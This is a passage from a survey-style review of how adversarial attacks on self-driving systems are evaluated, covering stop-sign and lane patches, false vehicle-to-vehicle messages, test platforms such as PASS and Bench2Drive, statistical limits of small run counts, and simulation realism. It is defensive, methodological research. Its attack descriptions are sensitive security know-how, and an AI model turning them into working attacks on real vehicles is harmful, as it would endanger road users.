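| Collision | No | No |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Route completion | 100% | 100% |
| Driving score | 100 | 80 |

All three frame scores are high under attack. Two of them are also well above zero without an attack, because the detector misses every sign beyond 30 metres. Only the score for the system-critical range is zero without an attack.

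A violation rate over repeated runs does not distinguish a car that stops just over the line from one that drives straight through. Shen and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the car stopped at all and how far past the line it went. In their tests at 10 mph, the car never stopped when ShapeShifter succeeded.

The collision rate, the share of runs in which the car hits something, depends heavily on the traffic. If the truck had blocked the road 3 metres beyond the line instead of 8, the same car would have hit it at about 6 mph. Time to collision is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current speed and direction. Its lowest value in a run shows how close the car came to a crash, but time to collision would not detect the violation at an empty junction, where there is nothing to hit.

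*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CARLA simulator's standard benchmark calculates a driving score. The benchmark takes route completion, the percentage of a planned route that the car covers, and multiplies it by a factor for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

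With these factors, very different failures can get nearly the same score. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that drives faultlessly to the halfway point and then stops for good. A car that finishes but runs three stop signs scores 51. The score also depends on the route. A patch that makes the car run every stop sign gives 80 on a route with one sign and 11 on a route with ten. Driving scores are therefore comparable only on the same route, and they need to be reported with a list of infractions.

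For a stop-sign patch, the violation rate is the natural main measure, and the distance the car travels past the line shows how severe each violation is. Route completion suits an attack meant to strand the car.

### Which frame score best predicts violations?

Whole-system tests are slow, so a frame score that reliably predicted their results would be valuable. The 2023 stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues allows a rough comparison of frame scores with violation rates for its 12 original and redesigned patches, at one speed for each detector.

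The patches, ranked from lowest to highest frame score over the whole approach, had violation rates of 0, 30, 40, 0, 0, 30, 100, 100, 0, 90, 100 and 100 percent. The correlation between score and violation rate is 0.69, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

Wang and colleagues also report a frame score for the system-critical range that correlates at 0.89 with the violation rate. Their averages start 5 metres from the sign, so they include road where the car can no longer stop. Starting at the shortest stopping distance for each speed raises the correlation to 0.92. The violation rates, in order of that score, are 0, 0, 0, 30, 0, 30, 40, 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100 percent, with only one adjacent pair out of order.

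This agreement is encouraging but partly built in, because the simulator dropped detections at the same filmed rates that go into the score. The comparison therefore shows that the critical range summarizes those rates well, not that filmed frames predict driving on a road. All 12 patches were also tested on the same driving stack. A stack with a different tracker could start violating at a different score, and a car that remembers signs needs the formulas from the production-car study instead.

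### Scores designed around the driving task

*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) builds the driving task into the score for a single component, the software that finds lane lines so that a car can stay in the middle of its lane. The usual accuracy score is the share of points on a detected line that fall within 20 pixels of the true line. It gives every point on every line the same weight, although nearby points and the lines of the car's own lane matter much more for steering.

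Sato and Chen proposed measuring how far the car drifts from the lane centre in one second of closed-loop driving. They simulated this driving with OpenPilot's steering software, shifting recorded camera images to match the car's new position. They tested four lane detectors in 100 one-second scenarios, with and without a 3.6 by 36 metre adversarial patch on the road.

| Lane detector | Accuracy under attack | Average largest drift under attack |
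|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m |

Under attack, LaneATT had the lowest accuracy and let the car drift furthest. SCNN had the highest accuracy, but PolyLaneNet kept the car closest to the centre. Across scenarios, the correlation between accuracy and drift under attack was weak for every detector, ranging from −0.27 to 0.08.

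Without an attack, the correlation between accuracy and drift was much stronger, from −0.57 to −0.65. Drift is an error, so a useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with it. Sato and Chen's results therefore suggest that the standard score works reasonably well in ordinary driving and fails under attack. They instead take the minus sign as evidence that improving accuracy may have made driving worse.

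They also designed a substitute that needs less computation because it uses one camera frame at a time. It applies the steering that results from that frame, then lets a simulated car follow the true lane centre for a few steps and records the largest drift. Its average correlation with the full one-second drift was 0.95 under attack and 0.59 without an attack. Ordinary accuracy correlated about as strongly as the substitute when there was no attack.

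The 0.95 is less useful than it looks because Sato and Chen had to simulate the attacked car's path up to each frame before scoring it. They had therefore already done much of the closed-loop work that the substitute was meant to avoid. The result shows that a single frame's effect on steering predicts drift well when the tester has frames from the attacked car's path, but not that frames from an ordinary recording would be enough.

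Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) took a similar approach to object detection in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network to forecast where a car would drive over the next few seconds, given a map and a list of the objects around it. To score a detector, they ran the network twice, once with the true list of objects and once with the detector's list, and compared the two forecasts.

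The planner gives each future position *x* a probability, *p*(*x* | objects), given a set of objects. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p*(*x* | true objects) and *p*(*x* | detected objects), summed over the forecast period. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect detector scores zero. Missing a fast car nearby usually changes the forecast and raises the score, while missing a parked car far behind has little effect.

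Philion and colleagues tested the score on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. They generated scenes where their score and standard ones disagreed about which detection errors were worse, and people agreed with their score 79 percent of the time. No car drove in the test, so the result is evidence only about human judgement.

The planner also limits the measure. Its inputs are three map layers and the ten nuScenes object classes, which do not include traffic signs, so a patch that hid a stop sign would leave the score at zero. Another planner might react differently to the same error. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a related measure, advises comparing only scores from the same planner.

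### Do offline errors predict driving?

End-to-end driving models have no separate detector to score, so developers often measure how much a model's steering differs from a human's or an expert program's on recorded drives. Many researchers call this open-loop test "offline" and closed-loop driving "online".

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA. They saved each network at up to 11 stages of training, measured each saved version's steering error on recorded drives, and had it attempt 25 trips. Their main comparison used the half of these versions with the lowest errors, in a town and weather that the networks had not trained on.

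The correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign, since lower error should mean more completed trips). This figure excludes the worst half of the models, which tends to weaken a correlation, but developers usually have to choose among their better models. In the detailed results, three networks with squared errors of 0.0065 or 0.0066 completed 4, 36 and 56 percent of their trips. With 25 trips each, chance could explain the gap between 36 and 56 percent, but not the much larger gap between 4 and 56 percent.

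An average error can hide a brief mistake that causes a crash. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks with similar average steering errors. One made a large error in a turn and crashed on every trip, while the other completed most of its trips.

Better test data helped more than most changes to the formula. Adding recordings from cameras angled to the left and right raised the correlation to 0.77, because those images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed from the correct path. An attack can push a car into such positions, and recordings of good driving contain few images from them.

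With the ordinary front camera, the best formulas reached about 0.65. One of them counted the frames in which the steering error exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle. It identified the best-driving network in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 for squared error. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not help, although a steering mistake at high speed should matter more.

Closed-loop measures also disagreed with one another. The correlation between distance driven per infraction and average progress towards the destination was only 0.44.

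*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared offline and online testing of automated driving networks. An earlier study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had examined whether large offline errors always lead to safety violations in a simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues found that large offline errors did lead to severe violations. A large offline error is therefore a useful warning, but a small average error does not guarantee safety, as the network that crashed on every trip shows.

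*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found even lower correlations between offline scores and closed-loop performance than Codevilla and colleagues had. It used 36 longer CARLA routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres, and more closed-loop measures. One reason for the low correlations is that recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so an average score is a poor measure of how a model handles emergencies. Another is that steering errors of equal size can have very different consequences, depending, for example, on whether the lane a car is merging into is empty or occupied. Aich and colleagues also cite a model that did well on a leaderboard based on offline scores without any camera input.

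Their remedy gives more weight to frames where the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on each frame with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. They then multiply the frame's error by this variation raised to a chosen power. The new score improved the correlation with closed-loop results by more than 13 percent in CARLA, and the improvement was larger on a small remote-controlled car.

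Nobody attacked the models in the Codevilla or Aich studies. An adversarial pattern might make a model wrong without making it uncertain, and weighting errors by uncertainty would then give less weight to the errors the tester needs to find.

### What component tests are still good for

A violation rate shows whether the car failed but not why, and component results can supply the reason. Wang and colleagues' fully redesigned patch failed against YOLOv5 at 25 mph, and the frame scores for each distance explain why. Between 10 and 15 metres, it hid the sign in only 4 percent of frames, while the smoother version, which caused one violation, hid it in 42 percent.

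Component tests can also screen out weak designs before more expensive tests, as Harman's engineers did before printing their altered speed-limit signs. For stop-sign patches, the score for the system-critical range is the better score to use for screening.

Repeating a component test costs very little, since a manufacturer could run the same footage through every new version of its detector.

Attack and defence designers also need component scores, because they improve a patch or a model through many small changes. If ten runs all end without a violation, designers can't tell from them which change would help, whereas a frame score usually shifts slightly each time.

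### Subtracting what the car does anyway

Cars in simulators miss signs, drift and crash without any attack, so a tester has to subtract that behaviour. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, give a formula for doing so in a study of corrupted text instructions to end-to-end driving models. At each time step *t*, they measure how far the car is from its position in the original recording, once with the attack and once without it. The excess deviation is the difference:

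Δₜ = (distance from the recorded position with the attack) − (distance from the recorded position without it)

Teymoorianfard and colleagues measure how much farther the car is from the recorded position with the attack than without it. If the car is 0.9 metres away under attack and 0.2 metres away without it, the excess is 0.7 metres. If it was 0.6 metres away without the attack, the excess is only 0.3 metres. They count an attack as successful if the average excess stays above a threshold for enough consecutive steps. Their default is 0.5 metres for at least four steps, so a momentary jump does not count.

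Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 3 metres cut the success rate for one model from 72 to 32 percent. The threshold treats all directions alike. At 30 mph a car covers half a metre in 0.04 seconds, so a slight change in speed can exceed the threshold while the car stays safely in its lane. The formula can also miss a real change. If the car drifts 0.6 metres to the right without the attack and 0.6 metres to the left with it, the excess is zero.

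Chance can also produce an excess, because two runs without an attack may differ through random variation in the simulator or the model. If any suitable stretch of a drive can count, a long drive offers many chances to find one. Testers can check how often this happens by applying the formula to pairs of unattacked runs. If 10 percent of those pairs count as successes, a 15 percent success rate is very little evidence that an attack works.

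The simplest way to measure an attack's effect on violations and collisions is to subtract the rate without the attack from the rate with it. Suppose the car crosses the line in three of ten scenarios with a clean sign and in five of the same ten with an attacked sign. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the attack may have caused anything from two to five new violations, depending on how many scenarios failed both times. Reporting the results for each pair of runs shows the actual number.

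Wang and colleagues excluded speeds at which the car sometimes ran a sign with no patch on it, which makes it easy to attribute a violation to the patch. But this also excludes scenarios in which the car could barely cope, where a weak attack might do the most harm.

### What ten runs can rule out

If an attack makes a car cross the line in one run out of ten on average, a test of ten runs has a 35 percent chance of recording no violations. More generally, if the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of recording none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

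A 95 percent confidence interval conventionally leaves 2.5 percent at each end. After *n* runs with no violations, the interval's upper limit for the violation probability *p* is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), the value at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.025.

| Runs, none with a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 36 | just under 10% |
| 72 | just under 5% |
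| 368 | just under 1% |
| 3,688 | just under 0.1% |

A tester interested only in the upper limit could put the whole 5 percent at that end, which gives a limit of 26 percent for ten runs without a violation and 63 percent for three. Either way, an attack that works about a quarter of the time could still produce no violations in ten runs. The production-car tests made three passes per combination, so a result with no successes would rule out even less. Three successes out of three are equally uncertain in the other direction, with a lower limit of 29 percent.

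Ten runs per attack can also be too few to compare two attacks. Wang and colleagues compared original patches that caused no violations in ten runs with partly redesigned ones that caused three or four, and reported *p*-values of 0.08 and 0.04. A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the two patches were equally effective, and researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives 0.21 and 0.09. If the original patch caused no violations in ten runs, the redesigned one would have to cause at least five in ten for this test to give a value below 0.05. The results for several of the full redesigns are not in doubt, because those patches caused violations in all ten runs.

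### Why pooling runs needs care

Combining results from several scenarios appears to solve the problem of small samples. About 80 of Wang and colleagues' runs with the original stop-sign patches were fair tests of the attack, and none ended in a violation. Treated as a single sample, these runs give an upper limit of 4.5 percent on the violation rate.

That limit applies to the average over eight combinations of attack, detector and speed, with ten runs each. If one combination had a true violation rate of 30 percent and the other seven had zero, the average would be 3.75 percent, which is within the limit. Adding runs in easy conditions would lower the limit without making the dangerous combination safer.

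Runs may also be less independent than they look. In the production-car tests, the three passes for each combination always had the same result. Because those passes used the same printed sign on the same car, it is safer to count 2 successes in 30 combinations than 6 successes in 90 runs. This widens the 95 percent interval for the success rate from about 2 to 14 percent to about 1 to 22 percent. Simulated runs have the same problem when they all use one set of filmed frames, or when the simulator reproduces the same drive exactly.

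An attacker can choose the road, the speed limit and the time of day, so the worst scenario matters more than the average. Testers should report the number of runs and violations for each scenario alongside any pooled figure. They should also rerun the worst scenario, because the highest violation rate among many small samples usually overstates that scenario's true rate.

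## What must a shared evaluation platform provide?

A violation rate measures how one patch affects one car with the tracker, brakes and road the testers chose. In the 2023 stop-sign study, the same patch at the same speed caused violations in between none and half of the runs, depending only on the tracker settings and how hard the car braked. Two laboratories that picked different settings could reach opposite conclusions about the same patch. A shared evaluation platform would prevent this by giving every laboratory the same driving systems, test roads and scoring rules.

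Shen and colleagues, who proposed such a platform in 2022, also wanted to stop laboratories from repeating each other's engineering. To test an attack in a simulator, researchers have to change how the simulator draws the scene or what the sensors report, and these changes are much the same from one attack to the next. Researchers also keep rebuilding the attacks. Three teams that shared some members each reimplemented RP2 without its designers' code, one for the 2022 simulations, one for the 2023 simulations and one for the production-car tests.

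Using the same simulator doesn't make results comparable. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial patches on three driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails. Sahu and colleagues tested three other attacks on Transfuser and Interfuser. Both studies used the first version of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving programs in the CARLA simulator, but they had no attack or driving program in common, so their results can't confirm or contradict each other.

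### What the platform has to include

Testers need to be able to replace any part of the driving stack without changing the rest. Otherwise they can't tell whether a car stopped because its detector still found the sign despite the patch or because its tracker retained the sign from earlier frames.

A shared platform must let researchers introduce attacks the way a real attacker would, through objects in the scene, the sensors or the software. It must also let them add defences at the right points. For example, a filter for sensor data belongs between the sensor and the software stack, and a check that two modules agree belongs inside the stack.

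A shared platform must give everyone the same scenarios and scoring, and each attack needs a matching run without it. Gupta and Passerone call for a standard benchmark for vehicle vision that shows how performance declines as conditions get worse, instead of giving a single score. For each attack, they would also report how large a change it makes, how many queries it needs and how well it transfers to other models. They would include computing delay and energy use, which matter for defences because a car has little time or power to spare.

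Each attack also needs a stated threat model. According to Shen and colleagues, earlier simulation tools for testing driving AI lacked one because their designers built them for safety, where nobody is trying to cause the failure. Wong and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who knows every parameter of the network that processes camera images but has no access to the rest of the driving program. The attacker can stick a patch on a road, sign or building, but can't change it afterwards or interfere with the car's GPS or LiDAR.

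Finally, tests of a defence should include an attacker who knows about it and redesigns the attack to get around it. Wong and colleagues found that patches could make TCP's network plan a wrong turn, but the car stayed on course because a rule in the program steered it towards the next GPS point on its route. When they disabled the rule, the attack worked. By their analysis, the rule makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30 percent of locations in one simulated town. An attacker who knew about the rule could search the remaining locations for one where it gives no protection.

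### PASS, module by module

Shen and colleagues called their platform PASS, the Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security. The software under test is called the driving model. Users can choose a complete stack, such as Apollo or Autoware, or assemble a simpler one from separate parts by editing a text file.

The "plant model", a term from control engineering, is the vehicle and its surroundings. In most tests, SVL, a simulator made by the electronics company LG, provides both. Text files describe each scenario, including the car's starting position and sensors, the road and any other vehicles or pedestrians. The team also has two real test vehicles, a converted Lincoln MKZ and a car-sized chassis, which it uses mainly to check and improve the simulation.

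A program called the bridge carries sensor data from the simulator to the driving model and control commands back. Users can add their own code to the bridge to alter data as it passes through.

PASS has three interfaces for adding attacks and defences. The first places flat images or solid objects anywhere in the simulated world. The second changes sensor data in the bridge, so a tester can imitate GPS spoofing or add a defence that checks the signal. The third replaces or adds parts inside the driving stack. For example, a tester could swap a clean detector for one with a backdoor, or add a module that compares two sources of information.

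The metric module collects data from all the other modules. It calculates system-level results, such as collisions, traffic violations and delays, as well as the frame scores that earlier studies used.

A test of ShapeShifter shows how these parts work together. The tester supplies the altered stop sign as an image, and the physical-world interface puts it on a sign in a simulated street. SVL draws the street from the car camera's position, and the bridge passes the picture to the driving model. Faster R-CNN detects signs in the picture and keeps any detection with a confidence of at least 0.3.

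The tracker also needs the distance to the sign. One version of the stack calculates it from the sign's size in the image, since stop signs come in standard sizes. Another uses the car's GPS position to look up the distance to the next intersection on a map. Once a tracked sign is within braking distance, the planner slows the car. The control software sends commands back through the bridge 100 times a second, SVL moves the car, and the camera's next picture shows the sign from the new position.

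During the run, the metric module records both the frames in which the detector missed the sign and the position where the car stopped. One run therefore gives a component-level and a system-level result.

The SIB test skipped the first half of this chain because the team made detections fail at preset rates. The test could show how the tracker and planner responded to missed detections, but not whether a printed sign would have caused them.

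*PASS*, an April 2022 workshop paper by Hu, Shen and colleagues, describes two hacking contests that used an early version of the platform. More than 100 teams took part. In one challenge, entrants designed a patch for the side of a truck and scored only if the simulated car crashed into it. Only a few entries caused a crash. One patch fooled the detector over 60 percent of the time but failed to cause a crash because the tracker retained a record of the truck.

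The PASS prototype covered 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios. Hu and colleagues wanted more scenarios, more types of interface and more driving systems, especially commercial ones. They also wanted a standard format for the data that modules exchange, so that new trackers or planners would work without special adaptation. PASS accepts plug-in defences, but its published design includes no procedure for attacking a defence again once its details are known.

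### MetAdv and real cars

*MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious platform with three layers. The top layer gives users one set of commands for choosing attacks and running tests. The middle layer operates the CARLA simulator, and the bottom layer passes control commands from the simulation to physical vehicles.

MetAdv includes 23 digital attacks, which make small changes to sensor data, and 10 physical ones, which put camouflage on objects. A language model can also generate dangerous behaviour for another road user, and the platform then adds traffic that makes a collision more likely. The systems under test include separate perception models, end-to-end models such as UniAD and VAD, and models built on language models.

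A platform needs threat models that specify what each attacker can reach, as the 23 digital attacks show. Camouflage requires only paint or a printed covering, but changing the raw data from a car's camera requires access to the camera or the car's computers. Liu and colleagues don't specify this access, so a user could easily compare the success rates of two attacks without noticing that they have very different requirements.

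The platform works with Apollo, OpenPilot and two small laboratory robots. According to the paper, it also works with five commercial vehicles, although the paper lists six models from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed. The paper doesn't explain how the platform controls these cars or what it can read from their software.

MetAdv can also involve a human driver. It records brain activity with electroencephalography, tracks eye movements and counts how often the driver takes over. Liu and colleagues suggest judging a system's resistance to attack partly by comparing takeover counts. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), which describes another platform for combined virtual and physical testing, notes that people who don't trust the software take over when they don't need to. A high count may therefore reflect a driver's distrust as well as a successful attack.

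The MetAdv paper is three pages long and reports no attack results. It describes what the designers say they built, but gives no evidence that an attack has the same effect in the simulator as on a connected car.

### Following a false message to a crash

The platform in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* tests false radio messages between vehicles. It contains 76 attack profiles in nine groups, which include false speeds, replayed messages and vehicles that do not exist.

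Before each run, an attack manager reads a plan that lists the attacking vehicles, what each one does and when. The attacking vehicles' messages travel through a simulated radio network. The receiving cars run three applications that can request a change of speed. One follows the vehicle ahead, one responds to emergency braking, and one watches for collisions at intersections. If their requests conflict, an arbiter program chooses between them, giving emergency braking the highest priority. A traffic simulator then moves the car, and the car's next message reports its new position and speed.

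The platform gives each message an identifier and logs it at every stage, so researchers can trace a crash back to its cause. In one case, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 metres per second (103 mph). The car behind was almost at a standstill, but its following application requested a speed of 18 metres per second. The arbiter accepted the request, and the car hit the stationary vehicle two seconds later at about 15 mph.

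The log can also show indirect effects. A stopped attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the car that received this message began to move. That car truthfully reported its own movement, and less than a second later another car received that report and accelerated too. A test that only edits recorded messages would miss the second car's reaction, because the recorded cars can't respond to the edits.

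The collision totals are less informative than these traces. Four of the nine attack groups had fewer collisions than the run without an attack. The run with false reports of heading and turning had nine more collisions than the unattacked run, but none of the cars in those crashes was acting on a false message at the time. Indirect effects might explain some of the increase, but so might chance, since each condition was run only once. The evidence is stronger for false speed reports, which coincided with the largest increase, because at least one car was acting on a false message in 17 of that run's collisions.

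Each run took three to four hours. Repeating all 11 conditions ten times with different random traffic would take about 330 to 440 hours of computing, which is feasible if several computers share the work.

The tests used one traffic scenario, with 20 percent of vehicles attacking and message security switched off. The platform also disabled the traffic simulator's normal safe-speed check while an application controlled a car, so a car with a similar check might have avoided some of these crashes. The platform includes no camera, detector or complete driving stack, so it can't test an adversarial patch. Its designers plan to add software that detects false messages.

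### Platforms with a different adversary, or none

Several other platforms cover part of the problem. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) links CARLA to a traffic simulator and a radio simulator through one configuration file. Its attacks move, remove or add LiDAR points, falsify messages between vehicles, or spoof GPS positions. Other driving software can connect to the platform, but the demonstration scores only a 3D object detector.

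*ALLUDE* (2026) offers 5,400 configurations for testing altered surfaces on objects, but it measures only detector accuracy, so even that many configurations don't make it a system-level test.

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tests whole driving programs, but its adversary is the surrounding traffic. In one method, an algorithm searches for where to start a cyclist so that the car crashes. SafeBench has 2,352 scenarios based on eight types of dangerous situation, and scores each program on ten measures, such as collisions and distance driven off the road. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) also uses hostile traffic, and adds realistic generated camera images for testing end-to-end models. Neither platform tests whether a patch can fool the car's perception.

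Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving models, does not include an attacker. It uses 220 short routes in CARLA, each with one difficult situation, such as a vehicle cutting in. Researchers could add an adversarial patch to a route, but they would have to define the threat model and attack measures themselves.

The table compares these platforms against the requirements. It leaves out *ALLUDE* and *Driving in Corner Case*, and lists Wong and colleagues' setup as "CARLA Leaderboard with patches".

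| Platform | Driving software tested | Where attacks enter | Scenarios | What it scores | What the attacker knows and can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | Modular stack, Apollo, Autoware | Scene, sensors, software | 45 stop-sign, almost 1,000 traffic-light | Violations, collisions, delay, frame scores | Depends on the attack; no procedure for adapting to a defence |
| MetAdv | Perception models, end-to-end models, Apollo, OpenPilot | Sensor data, object surfaces, traffic | Set by the user | Driver takeovers; no standard attack measure given | Not stated |
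| Vehicle-message platform | Three applications that set speed | Messages | One traffic scenario | Collisions and near misses | Controls some vehicles' messages; no defences yet |
| LiDAR and message platform | One 3D detector in the demonstration | LiDAR data, messages, GPS | Set by the user | Detector accuracy in the demonstration | Full knowledge of the detector in LiDAR attacks |
| CARLA Leaderboard with patches | Three published driving programs | Scene | Two locations in one town | Route completion, lane violations | Knows the image network only; patch is fixed once placed |
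| SafeBench | Four reinforcement-learning programs | Traffic | 2,352 | Ten driving measures | Searches for traffic that causes crashes |
| Bench2Drive | End-to-end models | None | 220 routes | Driving score, success rate, efficiency, comfort | No attacker |

PASS comes closest to meeting all the requirements. Wong and colleagues say that high-fidelity platforms such as PASS, Apollo and Autoware are harder to start using than CARLA, because users have to build their own driving system and scenarios. The Leaderboard supplies finished driving programs with a standard connection to the simulator, so an attacker can test them without changing their code.

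### When the test software does the driving

A flaw in a shared platform can also give every laboratory that uses it the same wrong result. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious example in Bench2Drive, whose controller turns a model's planned path into steering. The controller also calculates the angle towards the next point on the route, and uses that angle instead if it is smaller than the model's or if the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, this replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames.

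When the team stopped the controller from doing this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and its success rate fell from 30 percent to zero. VAD's score hardly changed, going from 52.37 to 52.49. For comparison, a simple program that used no sensor data, drove at a constant speed and steered towards the next route point scored 48.57 under the default rules.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not test attacks, but Bench2Drive's controller could hide the effect of a steering attack on UniAD. If a patch made the model plan a path out of the lane but the controller kept the car in the lane, researchers would wrongly conclude that UniAD had resisted the attack. The rule that protected TCP worked in a similar way, but it was part of TCP's own program, so it is reasonable to count it as part of that system's protection.

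Bench2Drive's comfort score has a different fault, which is that it favors cars that stand still. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts those without harsh movement, so every second a car is stationary counts as comfortable. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. An attack that stranded a car would probably raise the car's comfort score. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' corrected version scores comfort by distance driven, which reduces the correlation to 0.06.

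A platform should record both the steering the model requested and the steering the car received. Testers should also run every benchmark with a trivial driving program that ignores its sensors. If that program scores well, the benchmark measures little of what they care about.

### Who keeps it running

PASS depended on the SVL simulator, which LG stopped developing on January 1, 2022, almost four months before PASS was published at a workshop. LG explained that its engineers had to work on areas more important to its business, according to the minutes of a January meeting published by the Autoware Foundation (2022).

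A shared platform must be able to run without a private server, even if most of its code is public. LG left SVL's source code online, and users had already made more than 500 copies of the project. But the latest version needed an LG cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start simulations. LG promised only a reasonable effort to keep that service running until the end of June 2022, and had no plans to release the service's code or transfer the project. Volunteers behind *SORA SVL* began writing a local replacement for the service.

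PASS keeps its simulator separate from its driving model, which should make the simulator easier to replace. But the team modified the simulator, SVL, to accept attacks and reused the bridges that came with it, so a new simulator would need much of the same work again. A new simulator would also draw signs and move cars slightly differently, so the maintainers would have to rerun old attacks before comparing them with new ones.

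CARLA has lasted longer, but it has maintenance problems too. *ALLUDE* reports that CARLA was difficult to update because it is so closely tied to one version of the Unreal graphics engine, and therefore releases CARLA's roads and vehicles converted to a newer version. Wong and colleagues report that the CARLA Leaderboard lost its historical results when it moved to a new host in 2025.

Maintainers may also have to supply computing power. After the 2021 PASS contest, two of the five winning teams asked for an online version because the platform needed powerful graphics processors. Shen and colleagues planned a remote service for groups without the hardware. The service would let more laboratories take part, but they would depend on a server that somebody has to fund. It would be sensible to offer both the service and a complete version that laboratories can run on their own computers.

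### Tuning to the test

Once everyone uses the same scenarios, developers can improve their scores by fitting their systems to those scenarios. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) warns that models see Bench2Drive's test environments during training, so the benchmark is more of a "training" benchmark than a test on unfamiliar towns.

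In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much testing on familiar scenarios can overstate a driving model's performance. They built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned models were on average 22.8 percent lower on the changed routes. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent.

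The score of a rule-based program with perfect information about its surroundings fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 percent. This shows that a car can complete the changed routes, but not that they are as difficult as the original ones, because the team had extended the program to handle the new scenarios.

In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest learned models fell from a combined score of around 100 to zero. One of them received exact object positions instead of camera images, so the picture cannot explain its failure. It had apparently learned to avoid particular objects seen in training, rather than all solid objects in its path.

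Nobody has run an equivalent test for attacks and defences, but a defence could exploit a fixed benchmark. Suppose the benchmark contains only hiding attacks that begin after the car has started tracking a stop sign. Extending the tracker's memory from two seconds to 20 would defeat almost all of them. It would also keep a fake sign in memory for ten times as long, which the benchmark would not measure.

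Tuning an attack to a known road is more legitimate, because a real attacker can study a street before putting up a patch. The result is a fair worst case for that street if the threat model allows this preparation. An attack that depends on the simulator's own graphics is less useful. Wong and colleagues' patch made TCP stop in all three trials after they adjusted it for CARLA's lighting, colours and image resolution, but a patch made without the lighting adjustment failed.

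Keeping some scenarios secret would make tuning harder, but outside researchers could not check them for mistakes like the ones in Bench2Drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead publish all their routes and forbid developers to train on them, so they rely on developers' honesty. A platform could do both by keeping scenarios secret for a season, then publishing them and introducing new ones.

To test whether a defence can withstand an attacker who has studied it, a platform needs more than new scenarios. Wong and colleagues propose a leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others submit more robust driving programs. If the organisers published each defence and then reopened the contest to attackers, every defence would face attacks designed to defeat it.

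## How closely must a test resemble the road?

Most of the platforms described so far test driving software in a simulator, so their results matter only if a real car would respond to an attack in much the same way. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests, and distinguishes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a failure that happens in the simulator but not on the road, and engineers may then look for a fault that the driving system doesn't have. False confidence occurs when the system passes in the simulator but fails on the road. For example, a simulated car might stop for a stop sign with an adversarial patch that a real car would drive past.

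### What each kind of test leaves out

Each test environment makes different parts of the drive real, so the environments can't be ranked on a single scale of realism. A small physical car films a printed patch with a real camera in real light, but unlike a full-size car, it can stop within centimetres. A game-engine simulator such as CARLA can imitate a full-size car's braking, but it has to compute the light. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

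| Test environment | What it captures | What it leaves out for a printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded footage | Print, light and camera, if the pattern was there during filming | Any effect of the car's response on later frames |
| Game-engine simulation | The closed loop, with approximate vehicle dynamics | Print colours, real light, the camera's own processing |
| Simulation fed with measured detection rates | The average effect of real print, light and camera | Conditions that nobody filmed, and clusters of misses |
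| Scenes reconstructed or generated from footage | The look of real streets, sometimes in a closed loop | The printing, and fine detail from new viewpoints |
| Hardware in the loop | The car's real computer and its delays | Usually the light, the lens and the vehicle's movement |
| Small physical cars | Real light, camera and movement | The speed, weight and braking of a full-size car |
| Full-size vehicle on a closed site | The whole car and the real pattern | Ordinary traffic, and most speeds and weather |

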